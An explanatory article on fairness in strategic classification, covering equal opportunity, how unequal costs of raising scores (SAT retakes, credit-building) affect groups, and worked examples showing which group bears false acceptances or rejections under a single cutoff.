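# Equal opportunity when groups face different costs of reaching a positive classification

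## What does it mean to reach a positive classification, and what does it cost?

Lenders, employers, universities and public agencies often sort applicants with a classifier, a rule that takes recorded facts about a person and returns one of two decisions. A positive classification is the decision the person wants, such as a loan, a job or a university place. People who know roughly how the rule works can try to get that decision, for instance by retaking a test or opening a credit line. These steps take money, time or effort, and may take more for members of one group than for members of another. A rule that treats every applicant identically can then leave the two groups with unequal access.

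Two lines of research in computer science bear on this problem. One develops statistical definitions of fairness. The other, *strategic classification*, studies decision rules when people change their behavior in response to them. Moritz Hardt co-wrote an early paper in each, in 2015 and 2016, and most of the terms below come from those papers and later work that followed them.

### Scores, cutoffs and errors

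The recorded facts about a person are their *features*, such as income, exam marks, years of work and the number of open accounts. The institution wants to know the *true label*, which is 1 for a qualified person and 0 for anyone else. In lending, the true label is whether the borrower will repay, which nobody can observe on the day of the application. Most classifiers instead compute a *score*, a single number based on the features, and accept everyone whose score is at or above a *cutoff*. According to *Classification*, a chapter of the online textbook by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, the ideal score is the probability that a person with the given features has the label 1. The right cutoff on that scale depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. If both are equally bad, it is one half, but a lender that loses far more from a default than from a missed customer should set it higher.

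A classifier can make two kinds of mistake: a false positive, accepting an unqualified person, and a false negative, rejecting a qualified one. Their frequency is usually expressed through the *true positive rate*, the share of qualified people the classifier accepts, and the *false positive rate*, the share of unqualified people it accepts. Suppose 200 people apply for a loan, 100 of whom would repay. A classifier that accepts 80 of those 100 and 30 of the other 100 has a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 30%. Raising the cutoff can only lower these rates, and lowering it does the reverse, so an institution that changes only the cutoff trades one kind of mistake for the other.

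Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, built a fairness condition on the true positive rate. A classifier satisfies *equal opportunity* between groups A and B when

P(accepted | truly qualified, group A) = P(accepted | truly qualified, group B).

Equal opportunity therefore requires that, among people who would repay a loan, the same share get one in both groups. It places no limit on how people who would default are treated. A stricter condition from the same paper, *equalized odds*, also requires equal false positive rates. Both differ from demographic parity, which requires the two groups to have equal acceptance rates. Hardt, Price and Srebro objected that a bank could meet demographic parity by picking qualified applicants in one group and unqualified ones in the other. They also objected that demographic parity rules out even a perfect classifier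 when the groups repay at different rates, whereas a perfect classifier always satisfies equal opportunity.

They also pointed out a limit of their definition. It is "oblivious", meaning that it depends only on each person's group, true label and decision. An auditor can therefore check it without knowing how the score works, but it ignores the money or effort people spent before the decision. Two groups can both have a true positive rate of 80% even if the qualified members of one spent twice as much to be accepted. Some authors therefore define fairness in terms of effort. *Effort-Centric Fairness in Lending Decisions* (2026), for example, compares the average least effort that rejected applicants in each group would need to be accepted. Here "equal opportunity" means the statistical condition of 2016 unless the text says otherwise.

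### The order of play

These definitions treat the population as a fixed table with one row per person, but people can change what their row says. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) opens with the finding that children with more books in their parents' home tend to do better at school. An admissions office could use the number of books to predict which children will do well, until parents heard about it and bought books they didn't read to raise the number.

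The paper models the situation as a game between two players, Jury and Contestant. Jury first publishes a classifier. Contestant, who knows the classifier and the cost of every change, then decides whether to change his features before Jury applies the rule. Economists call this a Stackelberg game, in which the first player commits to a move and can choose it with the second player's response in mind. Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues argue that Jury can't rely on keeping the rule secret, because secrets leak, outsiders can often infer a rule from its decisions, and regulation sometimes requires disclosure.

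What the second player gains and loses fits into one line. In the version of Milli, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, a person with features x who changes them to x′ under the classifier f gets the utility

f(x′) − c(x, x′).

The first term is 1 if the classifier accepts x′ and 0 if it does not. The second is the *response cost*, whatever the person gives up to get from x to x′. Acceptance is worth 1, so a cost of 0.3 uses up 30% of the gain from being accepted. The person picks the x′ with the highest utility, which is called her *best response*.

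Working this out takes little effort. Someone whom the classifier already accepts stays put, because any change would cost something and gain nothing. Anyone else looks for the cheapest set of features that the classifier would accept. If it costs less than 1 she makes the change, and if it costs more she does nothing at all, since half a journey to the cutoff buys half of nothing. Take a person with a score of 55 who faces a cutoff of 70 and pays 0.05 for each point. The fifteen missing points cost her 0.75, so she moves and keeps 0.25. At a cutoff of 80 she would need 1.25, and she stays at 55. (At a cost of exactly 1 she is indifferent. Papers settle the tie differently, and with continuous scores it makes no difference to the results. In the numerical example below she moves.)

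Real applications have several features, and some are cheaper to change than others. Shrivastava, Manwani and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements*, solve the case in which the score is a weighted sum of features and each feature has a constant price per unit. Write w for the number of points that one unit of a feature adds to the score, α for the price of that unit, and β for the stakes, the amount by which a positive decision beats a negative one. A person then puts all her effort into the feature with the largest ratio w/α, and the furthest she can profitably raise her score is

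reach = β × (largest w/α).

People move only if their scores are below the cutoff by no more than this reach, and they stop exactly at the cutoff. Halving every cost or doubling the stakes doubles the reach.

There is good evidence that people adapt to the assessor. *AI assessment changes human behavior* (Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse, 2025) reports twelve studies with 13,342 participants. In one of them, 513 people imagined applying to a fictitious college. Those who were told that an AI would assess them described their approach to a task as more analytical than those who expected a human assessor (6.00 against 5.59 on a seven-point scale). They had no published rule to go by and were guessing what an AI would reward. Describing oneself differently takes almost no effort or money, so we can infer little from this result about what people do when a change requires either.

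The assumption that people find the best response is much less secure. In *The Double-Edged Sword of Behavioral Responses in Strategic Classification* (Ebrahimi, Vaccaro and Naghizadeh, 2024), 100 participants in an online survey saw how much each part of a college application counted and decided how to divide ten hours among the parts. With two equally weighted parts, 21 of 27 people found the best division. With four parts of unequal weight, 1 of 24 did. Most put too little time into the part that counted most. Milli and colleagues themselves think people are unlikely to play best responses. A model with a single score avoids the problem of dividing effort only by leaving that choice out. Real applicants will sometimes stop short of the cutoff or do more than they need to, and the best response is a benchmark for what a well-informed person could do.

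### Gaming and qualifying investment

*Gaming* changes a person's features but leaves their true label as it was, while a *qualifying investment* also makes the person truly qualified.

American credit scores offer a clear example of gaming. A cardholder can add someone else as an authorized user, and the account's history then counts towards that person's credit score too. A 2010 Federal Reserve study describes how this "piggybacking" can raise a score shortly before a loan application, and the concern that the resulting score misstates the person's creditworthiness. A newer study, reported in *Money*, put the increase at 22 to 42 points, depending on how long the person had been an authorized user. Kratovil, in *Mitigating the challenges of 'piggybacking'*, found polished online shops that sell a place on a stranger's card. The buyer pays a fee and her score goes up, but she is no more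 able to repay a loan than before.

A borrower who gets her finances in order raises her score and also becomes more likely to repay. Shrivastava and colleagues count this kind of financial discipline among the responses that can change the label itself.

Whether an applicant is investing or gaming depends on what the action causes, and an observer who watches only the applicant may be unable to tell. In *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019) imagine a software company that favours applicants who contribute to open-source projects. An applicant who contributes more is investing if writing such code makes people better engineers, but gaming if good engineers merely happen to write more of it and the applicant is trying to impress the company. The hours spent and the effect on the score may be the same in both cases. Preparation for the SAT,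 the American college admissions test, is also hard to classify. In *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation*, Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan (2018) treat it as gaming, though they grant that the courses also cover some of the knowledge on the test. That is a modelling choice, and a reader who thinks the courses teach something will discount their results for that case.

"Gaming" implies no blame here, although the word sounds like an accusation, and Miller and colleagues remark that the judgement behind it is usually that of whoever runs the system. Qualified people game too. A borrower who would certainly repay, but whose score falls a little short, may spend money to raise it and get the decision a better-informed lender would have given her anyway. *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (Alhanouti and Naghizadeh, 2025) models both qualified and unqualified people as able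 to cheat on an exam or study for it. Studying costs at least as much as cheating and tends to raise the score further, though nobody can predict exactly how much. In simpler models, a person knows exactly how much her spending will raise her score.

### Why the same step costs one group more

Hu and colleagues and Milli and colleagues independently added groups to the game, in papers for the same conference. Hu and colleagues divide the population into a lower-cost group A and a higher-cost group B, and assume that any given improvement in features costs a member of B at least as much as it costs a member of A. Milli and colleagues make the simpler assumption that every change costs B the same multiple of what it costs A.

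"Cost" in these papers covers more than the bill. Hu and colleagues start from a person who compares being accepted, less the hardship of paying, with being rejected. She moves if

v(accepted) − u(price) ≥ v(rejected),

where v is how much she values each decision and u turns a price into hardship. Somewhere there is a highest price she would pay. It rises with the gap between the two values of v and falls as the hardship of a given expense grows. Dividing the actual price by this maximum puts it on the scale on which acceptance is worth 1. Group B's cost can therefore be higher because its members face a higher price, because the same expense hurts them more, or because acceptance is worth less to them. Some invented figures show how these differences end up in the same number.

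| Case | Price of one point | Most the person would pay | Cost of one point when acceptance is worth 1 | Points within reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | $50 | $1,000 | 0.05 | 20 |
| Group B faces a higher price | $100 | $1,000 | 0.10 | 10 |
| The same expense hurts group B more | $50 | $500 | 0.10 | 10 |
| Acceptance is worth less to group B | $50 | $500 | 0.10 | 10 |

In the credit example, one applicant might face a higher price because she has to buy her place on a card from a shop, while another has a parent who adds her for nothing. In the second case, the price can be the same but harder for one family to pay. A $500 fee is an annoyance to some families and a month's rent to others. Hu and colleagues class all three cases as disadvantage. That seems right for the first two but less clear for the third, in which a person values the loan less, since she may have better offers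 elsewhere.

The differences can also cancel out. If acceptance mattered twice as much to group B as to group A, and the price were also twice as high for B, the two groups would have the same reach, although B's members would still pay twice as much. Price lists alone therefore cannot establish that one group "faces higher costs" in these models, because that also depends on hardship and stakes.

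### A numerical example

The rest of the discussion uses one example. An institution scores applicants from 0 to 100. In each group, scores are spread evenly across this range, and a person is truly qualified if her original score is 50 or more. Half of each group is therefore qualified, and the groups do not differ before anyone reacts to the rule.

Acceptance is worth 1 to everybody. Raising a score by one point costs a member of group A 0.05 and a member of group B 0.10, so a member of A can gain up to 20 points before the cost exceeds the value of acceptance, and a member of B up to 10. All such changes are gaming, so someone who starts at 45 and raises her score to 60 is still unqualified. The institution observes only the final score.

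For any cutoff t, the people who raise their scores to reach it are the members of A who start between t − 20 and t and the members of B who start between t − 10 and t. If t is 70, a member of A with an original score of 55 reaches it at a cost of 0.75 and gets in, but an equally qualified member of B with the same score does not try, because it would cost 1.50.

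## Do groups really face different costs?

The numerical example uses invented prices of 0.05 and 0.10 a point. To measure real prices, a researcher would have to find out how much money and time members of each group spend to gain the same number of points. This is hard, and researchers more often record how many people in each group take some step, such as retaking a test, or what score they end up with. Neither measures cost, because if members of group B retake a test less often, they may face a higher price, but they may also want the place less, start too far below the cutoff for a retake to help, or not know that they can retake it.

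### Admissions tests

The largest body of data is on the SAT and covers nearly 14 million students who finished high school between 2006 and 2014. Goodman, Gurantz and Smith (2020), in *Take Two! SAT Retaking and College Enrollment Gaps*, found that only about half of the students who take the test retake it. Students with family incomes below $50,000 were 21 percentage points less likely to retake it than high-income students, and Black, Hispanic and Native American students were 9 points less likely than white students. For the ACT, the other large American admissions test, *Best vs. All* (2021) cites retest rates of 36% for students whose parents did not attend college and 62% for those with a parent educated beyond a bachelor's degree, even though the testing companies subsidize low-income students.

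The fee can explain only part of these differences in behavior. An SAT sitting cost roughly $40 to $60, but low-income students who obtained a waiver could take the test twice for free. Goodman and colleagues found that waiver users retook more often, which is consistent with the fee deterring students, though students who seek out a waiver may also be more motivated. Yet 53% of those who used a waiver the first time did not take the second free test. When students first took the SAT predicted retaking better than anything else in the data. More than 40% of Black, Hispanic and Native American students first took it in their last year of school, compared with just over 20% of white and Asian students. By then few test dates remain before college applications are due, so some of these students may have no chance to retake it, whatever the fee.

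People who choose to retake a test differ from people who don't, so simply comparing their scores would be misleading. To avoid this problem, Goodman and colleagues used the fact that a student who scored just under a multiple of 100, say 1490, was about one percentage point more likely to retake than an otherwise similar student who scored 1500. With 12 million students, that small difference was enough to isolate the effect of the retake. On the scale used then, from 600 to 2400, the second total was on average 46 points higher than the first. Many colleges also combined a student's best section scores from different days, a practice called *superscoring*. One retake raised the superscore by 88 points overall and by 109 points for low-income students. Retaking raised the chance of enrolling in a four-year college by 13 percentage points overall and by 30 for low-income students.

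Most of the gap between groups comes from something other than unequal retake rates. If low-income students retook the test as often as high-income ones, an extra 20.6% of them would gain about 109 points each. That would raise their group's average by about 23 points and close 9% of a 250-point gap. Equal retake rates by race would close about 4% of the race gap in scores. In four-year college enrollment, equal retake rates would close up to 10% of the income gap among all high school graduates and up to 7% of the race gap. These estimates assume that new retakers would gain as much as existing ones did and that colleges would not raise their standards in response.

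In 2016 Tennessee began offering every final-year student a free ACT retake, and from 2017 students could take it at school on a school day, so they no longer had to pay a fee, travel or give up a Saturday. Covelli and Corcoran (2023), in *ACT Testing Policy in Tennessee*, compared students before and after the change, using records of 350,978 people. The retake rate rose by 20.4 percentage points among students who had never counted as economically disadvantaged, and by 13 points more among those who had. But the average best score did not change for the first group and fell very slightly for the second.

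Covelli and Corcoran's results suggest that money and inconvenience caused much of the gap in retaking, but that the gap in retaking caused little of the gap in scores. They suspect that students who wanted to improve their scores were already retaking. But the study had no control group, because every student in the state got the offer, and the state paid for it by dropping practice tests in grades 8 and 10, which may itself have lowered scores.

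Preparation costs far more than a retake. According to Brookings' *Exam ready* (2025), a review of the evidence, one large company charges between $175 and $364 an hour for private SAT tutoring, while a well-known online course is free. In a national survey from 2012, 69% of high school juniors in the top fifth by socioeconomic status had prepared for an admissions test, taken one, or both, compared with just under half of those in the bottom three fifths. The hourly fees can't be converted into a price per point, because Brookings found no study of how many points an hour of tutoring adds. A free course still takes time. In a randomized trial by the company behind the ACT, students with free access to its online course scored no better than the others. More than half never opened it, and the rest spent an average of 2.1 hours on it.

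Retaking a test can raise a student's score even if she has learned nothing, because scores depend partly on luck. In *Effort Matters in Score-Based Admissions*, Ling, Sen and Ziani (2026) model this with a fixed cost of retaking that is lower for wealthier students. Suppose luck in each of two section scores is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 30 points, and is independent between sections and days. A student who takes the test twice and submits the better total gains about 24 points on average. Under superscoring, which combines her best score in each section, she gains about 34. A student who can't afford the retake gets neither gain. Ling and colleagues assume the difference in cost and simulate the retake rates, so their model is not evidence that such a difference exists, but it does explain how an admissions rule can enlarge one.

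### Credit scores

A credit score rewards habits that take time to build. According to The Independent's *How I raised my credit score over 30 points*, the two largest weights in the widely used FICO score are 35% for a record of on-time payments and 30% for utilization, the share of a person's credit limit that they have borrowed. If two people each owe $500, one with a $5,000 limit has a utilization of 10%, while one with a $1,000 limit has a utilization of 50%. The second person must repay $200 to reach 30%, the level that credit advisers usually recommend. People with lower limits must therefore repay more to reach the same utilization when they owe the same amount, and *Credit Access in the United States* (2025), by Hendren, Bakker and colleagues, finds that low limits are associated with low scores.

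Someone with no payment record has to pay to build one. *The Market for Credit-Building* (Nair and Crawford 2026), a study for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, describes the two main products. A secured credit card requires a deposit, typically equal to the card's credit limit of $200 to $1,000. With the usual credit-builder loan, the lender holds the borrowed money in a locked account and releases it after the borrower has made monthly payments, with interest and fees, for 6 to 24 months. A single late payment reported to the credit bureaus can also lower the borrower's score by 100 points or more. A $200 deposit is a greater hardship for a household without savings.

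Financial Health Network's *Credit Builder Loans and Rent Reporting* (2025), a study conducted with Self, a company that sells such products, found that most users with a limited credit history had a score within 60 days. Raising an existing score may take longer. The Independent describes a 23-year-old who gained 30 points over ten months with her own card. Hers is only one case, but the authorized users in the study that Money reported gained about as much from a relative's card, without any credit activity of their own.

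Nair and Crawford estimate that 25.1 million American consumers have no credit score or credit file and another 38.7 million have damaged or constrained credit, while only 4.19 million hold a secured card or a credit-builder loan. The credit records they used contain no information on income or race, so they can show where the need is and what the products cost, but not whether one group pays more than another for the same rise in score.

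Hendren and colleagues linked the credit records of more than 25 million Americans to census and tax data. They found that by their mid-twenties, people who are Black, come from low-income families or grew up in certain regions have markedly lower credit scores than their peers. This difference in outcomes could arise because the same improvement costs these groups more, because they start further down, or because they repay less often. *Why do some people pay loans on time?*, a Minneapolis Fed article about the same research, describes strong differences in repayment between the places where people grew up, so the third explanation can't be ruled out. Simulations with credit scores, such as the one by Milli and colleagues, have to assume the difference in cost.

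Job applicants also adapt, for instance by tailoring a résumé to the job description and to the software that will read it. Access to a good AI writing tool could be the unequal cost here, and some proposed hiring schemes try to offset it. To measure the inequality, one would need to compare the time and money that two equally qualified applicants spend to get the same result from the same screening system. Knowing who pays for which tool would not be enough, since a free tool might work just as well. Applicants would also need some idea of what the system rewards.

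### Not knowing the rule

Not knowing the rule has the same effect as paying a higher price. A member of group A pays 0.05 per point. If she spends half her money on something the lender ignores, each point that counts costs her 0.10, the same price a well-informed member of group B pays.

Avasarala, Wang and Ziani (2025), in *The Disparate Effects of Partial Information in Bayesian Strategic Learning*, study applicants who have only partial information about a scoring rule. In their model, an institution scores applicants by a weighted sum of their features. Applicants see each weight with a random error added, and the typical size of that error, σ, depends on how much the institution discloses. They try to maximize their score minus the cost of changing their features, and there is no cutoff. With a single feature of weight w, a change of size d adds wd to the score and costs ½ad², so each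 further step costs more than the one before. The value of a is smaller for group A than for group B.

A *naive* person takes the signal at face value and changes her feature by the signal divided by a. The errors cancel out in the average score, which rises by w²/a however noisy the signal is. They don't cancel out in the cost, because it grows with the square of the change, and a person who overrates the weight overspends by more than a person who underrates it saves. Her average net gain comes to

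(w² − σ²) / 2a.

A small a increases the magnitude of this figure, whether it is positive or negative. Group A gains more than group B as long as the error is smaller than the true weight. Once the error is larger, group A loses more, because lower costs let its members make bigger mistakes. These losses grow without limit as the noise increases.

A *Bayesian* person starts with a prior belief about the weight and moves her estimate only part of the way towards the signal. Her new estimate is an average of the two, in which the signal counts for a share γ²/(γ² + σ²) and the prior belief for the rest, where γ measures her initial uncertainty. When the signal is very noisy she almost ignores it, so her losses stay bounded. The following figures are for a true weight of 1, a cost parameter of 1 for group A and 2 for group B, and Bayesian applicants who initially expect a weight of 0.5 with γ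 equal to 1.

| Typical error in the signal (σ) | Naive, group A | Naive, group B | Bayesian, group A | Bayesian, group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (full disclosure) | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.34 | 0.17 |
| 1.41 | −0.50 | −0.25 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| 3 | −4.00 | −2.00 | 0.35 | 0.18 |
| No usable signal | unlimited loss | unlimited loss | 0.38 | 0.19 |

For Bayesian applicants, the gap between the groups falls from 0.25 to about 0.17 and then rises to 0.19. Avasarala and colleagues prove that this can happen in general, and conclude that an intermediate level of disclosure often gives the smallest disparity. This is hard to accept as a recommendation. In the example, the gap narrows because both groups do worse, and the naive groups become equal when both get nothing. Avasarala and colleagues also observe that, in the naive case, each group does best under full disclosure.

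The argument for secrecy weakens further if the groups start out knowing different things. *Desirable Effort Fairness and Optimality Trade-offs in Strategic Learning* (Efthymiou, Fedorova and Podimata, 2025) models people who infer the rule from the features and scores of others in their own group. If nobody a person knows has a mortgage, she can't learn how a mortgage affects a score, and in the model she acts as though it has no effect.

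Suppose two features each have a weight of 1 and everyone has a cost parameter of 1. Group A knows both weights, but group B knows only the first. Without disclosure, a member of A raises her score by 2 and a member of B by 1, although they face identical costs. Full disclosure removes the gap. If B's cost parameter is 2 instead, disclosure narrows the gap from 1.5 to 1, and the remaining gap is due only to cost. Avasarala and colleagues find the same tendency in their version with unequal prior beliefs. When the higher-cost group also knows less, telling everyone more can help it catch up.

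Institutions may also not disclose a fairness constraint that they apply to the groups. Lv, Zheng and colleagues (2026) prove in *Partial Fairness Awareness* that, in their model, hiding such a constraint raises both groups' response costs because people can't adjust accurately to what the institution will accept.

All of this is theory, and there is much less measured evidence that one group knows less than another about a real rule. Goodman and colleagues found that, among web searches about retaking the SAT, the most common related query was whether one can retake it. Some students evidently don't know, but search records don't show which group they belong to.

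### How people respond to a real cutoff

Even people who can see the rule may not respond as the models assume. In the survey by Ebrahimi and colleagues, participants knew the weights, but most divided their hours badly when there were four weights. In the SAT data, students who scored 1490 retook the test more often than students who scored 1500, though few colleges or state programs set a requirement at such round numbers. Some may have guessed that admissions officers pay attention to the first digits, and others perhaps wanted a rounder number.

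Chile is a cleaner case because a central system assigns university places by formula. Universities fix the weights of the exams and school grades before anyone sits the exams, and each program's cutoff is the score of the last person admitted. Frisancho, Gallegos and González (2026), in *Lasting Effects of Retaking College Admission Exams*, followed 19,387 first-time applicants from 2010 whose scores fell close to the cutoff of their preferred program. About 10% of those just above the cutoff retook the exam the next year, and the rate was 4.3 percentage points higher among those just below it. Missing the cutoff therefore led some applicants to try again, but roughly 86% of those who barely missed it did not.

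In a model with a constant price per point, nearly all applicants who missed a program's cutoff by only a point or two should have retaken the exam. But the cost of a retake in Chile is mostly fixed. The applicant gives up a year and pays a fee of $40 to $50, which the system waives for eligible first-time applicants but not for people who repeat the exam. Many also buy tutoring, and their spending on it is not in any official record. Making up one point can therefore cost as much as making up ten. Most of these applicants also had a place in another program, so they had less to gain from a retake than someone whose only alternative was rejection. Retakers and other applicants differed little in family background. Retakers' mothers averaged 12.8 years of schooling and other applicants' mothers 12.5, and household incomes were almost equal.

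Applicants who retook the exam because of the near miss improved their scores by 0.27 standard deviations and had better chances of admission. Fifteen years after the first exam, however, they had graduated at the same rate as comparable applicants who had not retaken it, and from programs with similar average earnings. Frisancho and colleagues conclude that retaking mainly reshuffles places among applicants. If so, many retakers must have overestimated the financial stakes, and an applicant who couldn't afford the extra year lost her preferred program but probably not much income. The American results suggest that low-income students do benefit from retaking. It moved them into colleges with graduation rates 16 percentage points higher, though Goodman and colleagues had too few years of data to establish whether more of those students finished a degree.

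## Who is wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected when everyone faces one cutoff?

If every applicant paid the same price per point, gaming would waste money but need not cause mistakes. Suppose a university wants to admit everyone who starts at 50 or more, and knows that applicants can gain up to 20 points. It can set the cutoff at 70, which all of those applicants and no others can reach. Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues proved in 2015 that, for a broad class of costs, an institution that knows what each change costs can come very close to the best possible accuracy.

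One cutoff can't correctly separate qualified from unqualified applicants when two groups face different costs of raising their scores. An applicant with a score of 65 may be a member of A who started at 45 or a member of B who started at 55, and the institution sees only the 65. Hu and colleagues worked out which mistakes result.

### The lowest and highest sensible cutoffs

Take a single score, and let c(x) be the cost of raising it from the bottom of the scale to x. Moving from x up to y then costs c(y) − c(x). Each group has its own cost function, and the model's central assumption, the *cost condition*, is that

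c_A(y) − c_A(x) ≤ c_B(y) − c_B(x) for every x and every higher y.

The groups may also differ in their score distributions and in τ, the minimum score at which a member is truly qualified. Hu and colleagues assume that τ is no higher for B than for A. They reason that SAT scores differ by race even before anyone games them, so a given score may understate a disadvantaged student's ability. In the numerical example, τ is 50 for both groups. The institution knows all of this but must publish one rule for everybody. It incurs one penalty for each unqualified person it accepts and another for each qualified person it rejects.

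Since acceptance is worth 1, nobody spends more than 1 to get it. The furthest score that a just-qualified person will pay to reach is therefore

σ = c⁻¹(c(τ) + 1),

where c⁻¹ converts a total cost back into a score. A cutoff at σ classifies that group perfectly, because everyone who starts at τ or above can reach it and nobody below τ can. In the example, c_A(50) is 50 × 0.05 = 2.5. Adding 1 gives 3.5, which buys a score of 70, so σ_A is 70. For group B the total goes from 5 to 6, and σ_B is 60.

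σ_B can never be higher than σ_A under these assumptions. The just-qualified member of A starts at least as high as her counterpart in B and pays no more for any improvement, so she gets at least as far on the same spending.

A cutoff below σ_B can be reached by some unqualified members of both groups. Raising it to σ_B excludes all the unqualified members of B and some of those in A, and every qualified person can still reach it. A cutoff above σ_A excludes qualified members of both groups, and lowering it to σ_A admits more of them without admitting anyone unqualified. An institution that wants to avoid both kinds of mistake will therefore choose a cutoff between σ_B and σ_A, inclusive.

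Within that range, every qualified member of A can reach the cutoff and no unqualified member of B can, so the only possible mistakes are false acceptances in A and false rejections in B. The penalties affect how many mistakes of each kind there are, but as long as both penalties are above zero, they don't change which group gets which kind.

The argument works only if the perfect cutoff for A is no higher than the exam's maximum score. If people were qualified only from 85, that cutoff would be 105, above the maximum of 100. Even a cutoff of 100 would admit unqualified members of A who started at 80.

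### The errors in the numerical example

The lowest starting score that succeeds at a cutoff t is c⁻¹(c(t) − 1). In the example, this is t − 20 for A and t − 10 for B.

| Cutoff | Lowest successful start, A | Lowest successful start, B | Errors in group A | Errors in group B | True positive rate, A | True positive rate, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 30 | 40 | 20% wrongly accepted | 10% wrongly accepted | 100% | 100% |
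| 60 | 40 | 50 | 10% wrongly accepted | none | 100% | 100% |
| 65 | 45 | 55 | 5% wrongly accepted | 5% wrongly rejected | 100% | 90% |
| 70 | 50 | 60 | none | 10% wrongly rejected | 100% | 80% |
| 80 | 60 | 70 | 10% wrongly rejected | 20% wrongly rejected | 80% | 60% |

The error rates are shares of the whole group. An institution that ignored how people respond to a cutoff would choose 50, which lets in unqualified people from both groups. The one-directional pattern therefore applies to institutions that anticipate gaming and correct for it.

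With a cutoff of 65, an unqualified member of A who started at 48 is accepted, while a qualified member of B who started at 53 is rejected. When the true thresholds for being qualified differ between the groups, this can happen even to two people with the same starting score. In one of Hu and colleagues' examples, scores run from 0 to 1 and costs are 3x for A and 4x for B. Members of A are qualified if they start at 0.4 or above, and members of B if they start at 0.3 or above. With a cutoff of 0.64, an unqualified member of A who starts at 0.35 is accepted, and a qualified member of B who starts at 0.35 is rejected.

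Any sharp cutoff separates people who are almost alike. *Individual Fairness In Strategic Classification* (2026) shows that fixed cutoffs always violate the principle that similar people should get similar treatment, even when there are no groups. When groups face unequal costs, the dividing line also falls at a different starting score for each group.

The wrongly accepted members of A gain less than they appear to in the table. When the cutoff is 65, they start between 45 and 50 and reaching it costs them between 0.75 and 1, so on average they keep only an eighth of the value of acceptance. A qualified member of B who starts at 53 is rejected and loses the full value.

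Statistical equal opportunity holds at 60, where both true positive rates are 100%, and fails at every higher cutoff in the range. Equalized odds fails at every cutoff in the range. At 60, the false positive rate is 20% in A and zero in B. The false positive rates first become equal at 70, where the true positive rates differ by 20 percentage points.

### Which group gets the errors

If the groups are equally large and both mistakes are equally bad, the institution in the example has no reason to prefer any cutoff between 60 and 70. Each point by which it raises the cutoff removes 1% of A from the wrongly accepted and adds 1% of B to the wrongly rejected. Any imbalance pushes it all the way to one end. It chooses 70 if

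(A's share of applicants) × (penalty for a false acceptance) > (B's share) × (penalty for a false rejection),

and 60 if the inequality is reversed. A lender that loses more from a default than from a missed customer will go to 70, and all the errors will then be rejections of qualified members of B. If B makes up only a quarter of applicants, the lender will do so unless a false rejection is more than three times as bad as a false acceptance.

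Braverman and Garg (2020), in *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification*, found a similar effect of group size with scores that follow a bell curve. In their model, the probability of being qualified rises gradually with the score, and the groups differ only in size and costs. They prove that the common cutoff with the highest overall accuracy is less accurate for the smaller group, whether its costs are higher or lower, provided that the difference in costs isn't extreme. This cutoff lies closer to the one that suits the majority. They call the smaller group disadvantaged in both cases, but the word fits only a high-cost minority. Accuracy is lower for a low-cost minority because the institution accepts too many of its members, who benefit from the error.

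The institution's choice of cutoff also depends on the shape of the cost function. In the example each point costs the same, so a graph of total cost against score is a straight line and costs are *affine*. Costs are *convex* if each point costs more than the last, and *concave* if each costs less. Hu and colleagues prove that the institution chooses σ_A when costs are strictly convex, chooses σ_B when they are strictly concave, and is indifferent when they are affine. The proof assumes groups of equal size with evenly spread scores, equal penalties, and costs for A that are a fixed fraction of B's.

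Each group has a lowest starting score from which a person can reach the cutoff. The institution misclassifies people who start between those two scores. If raising a score costs group A half as much as group B, the cost of crossing that gap is always 1 for a member of B, wherever the cutoff is. When costs are convex, each extra point costs more at higher scores, so a high cutoff narrows the gap and fewer people fall into it. When costs are concave, the reverse holds and a low cutoff is better. The invented cost functions below keep 50 as the true threshold and 60 as the cutoff that classifies B perfectly.

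| Shape of costs | B's cost function (A pays half) | Errors at σ_B | Errors at σ_A | Institution's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affine | 0.1x | 10% of A wrongly accepted (cutoff 60) | 10% of B wrongly rejected (cutoff 70) | indifferent |
| Convex | x²/1100 | 12.6% of A wrongly accepted (cutoff 60) | 10% of B wrongly rejected (cutoff 68.6) | 68.6 |
| Concave | 1.48√x | 9.1% of A wrongly accepted (cutoff 60) | 10% of B wrongly rejected (cutoff 70.9) | 60 |

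Convex costs seem more natural for an exam on which the last few marks are the hardest to gain, and under convex costs the errors fall on group B. But the differences in the table are small, and an uneven distribution of scores can easily outweigh them. If 20% of B started between 50 and 60 and only 10% of A between 40 and 50, the institution would choose a cutoff of 60 over 68.6 under convex costs. For arbitrary distributions, Hu and colleagues can conclude only that the best cutoff is somewhere in the range.

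### Several features

Most applications contain more than one feature. If the cost of changing each feature is constant per unit and the true label depends on a weighted sum of the features, each group again has a single reach, and the problem reduces to the single-feature case already solved.

Suppose a college scores applicants by adding their test mark to twice their number of activities. Each extra mark costs a member of A 0.05 and each activity costs her 0.20, while either costs a member of B 0.20. At a total cost of 1, a member of A can gain 20 points through marks or 10 through activities, so she works on her marks. A member of B can gain 5 points through marks or 10 through activities, so he adds activities. The reaches are 20 and 10, as before, and the perfect cutoffs are again 20 and 10 points above the true threshold. Since no feature costs B less than it costs A, B's reach can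 never exceed A's.

Hu and colleagues prove that, here too, a rule that no other rule improves on makes only false acceptances in A and only false rejections in B. Their proof compares a rule with every alternative, including rules that accept anyone who clears either of two boundaries. But an institution that must use one weighted sum may do better by dropping test marks, if activities alone predict success nearly as well. It would then reject some qualified members of A whose strength was in the test, so A's errors would no longer all be false acceptances.

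### If the institution misjudges the costs

The institution in the model knows both cost functions exactly. Suppose it believed that a point costs 0.05 in A and 0.10 in B, but the true figures were 0.04 and 0.08. The reaches would then be 25 and 12.5 points, and its cutoff of 60 would admit unqualified people from both groups, starting at 35 in A and 47.5 in B. If the true costs were 0.0625 and 0.125, a cutoff of 70 would wrongly reject 4% of A and 12% of B. In each case, both groups face the same type of error. But the lowest successful start is still lower in A than in B, because that ordering depends only on the cost condition, not on what the institution knows.

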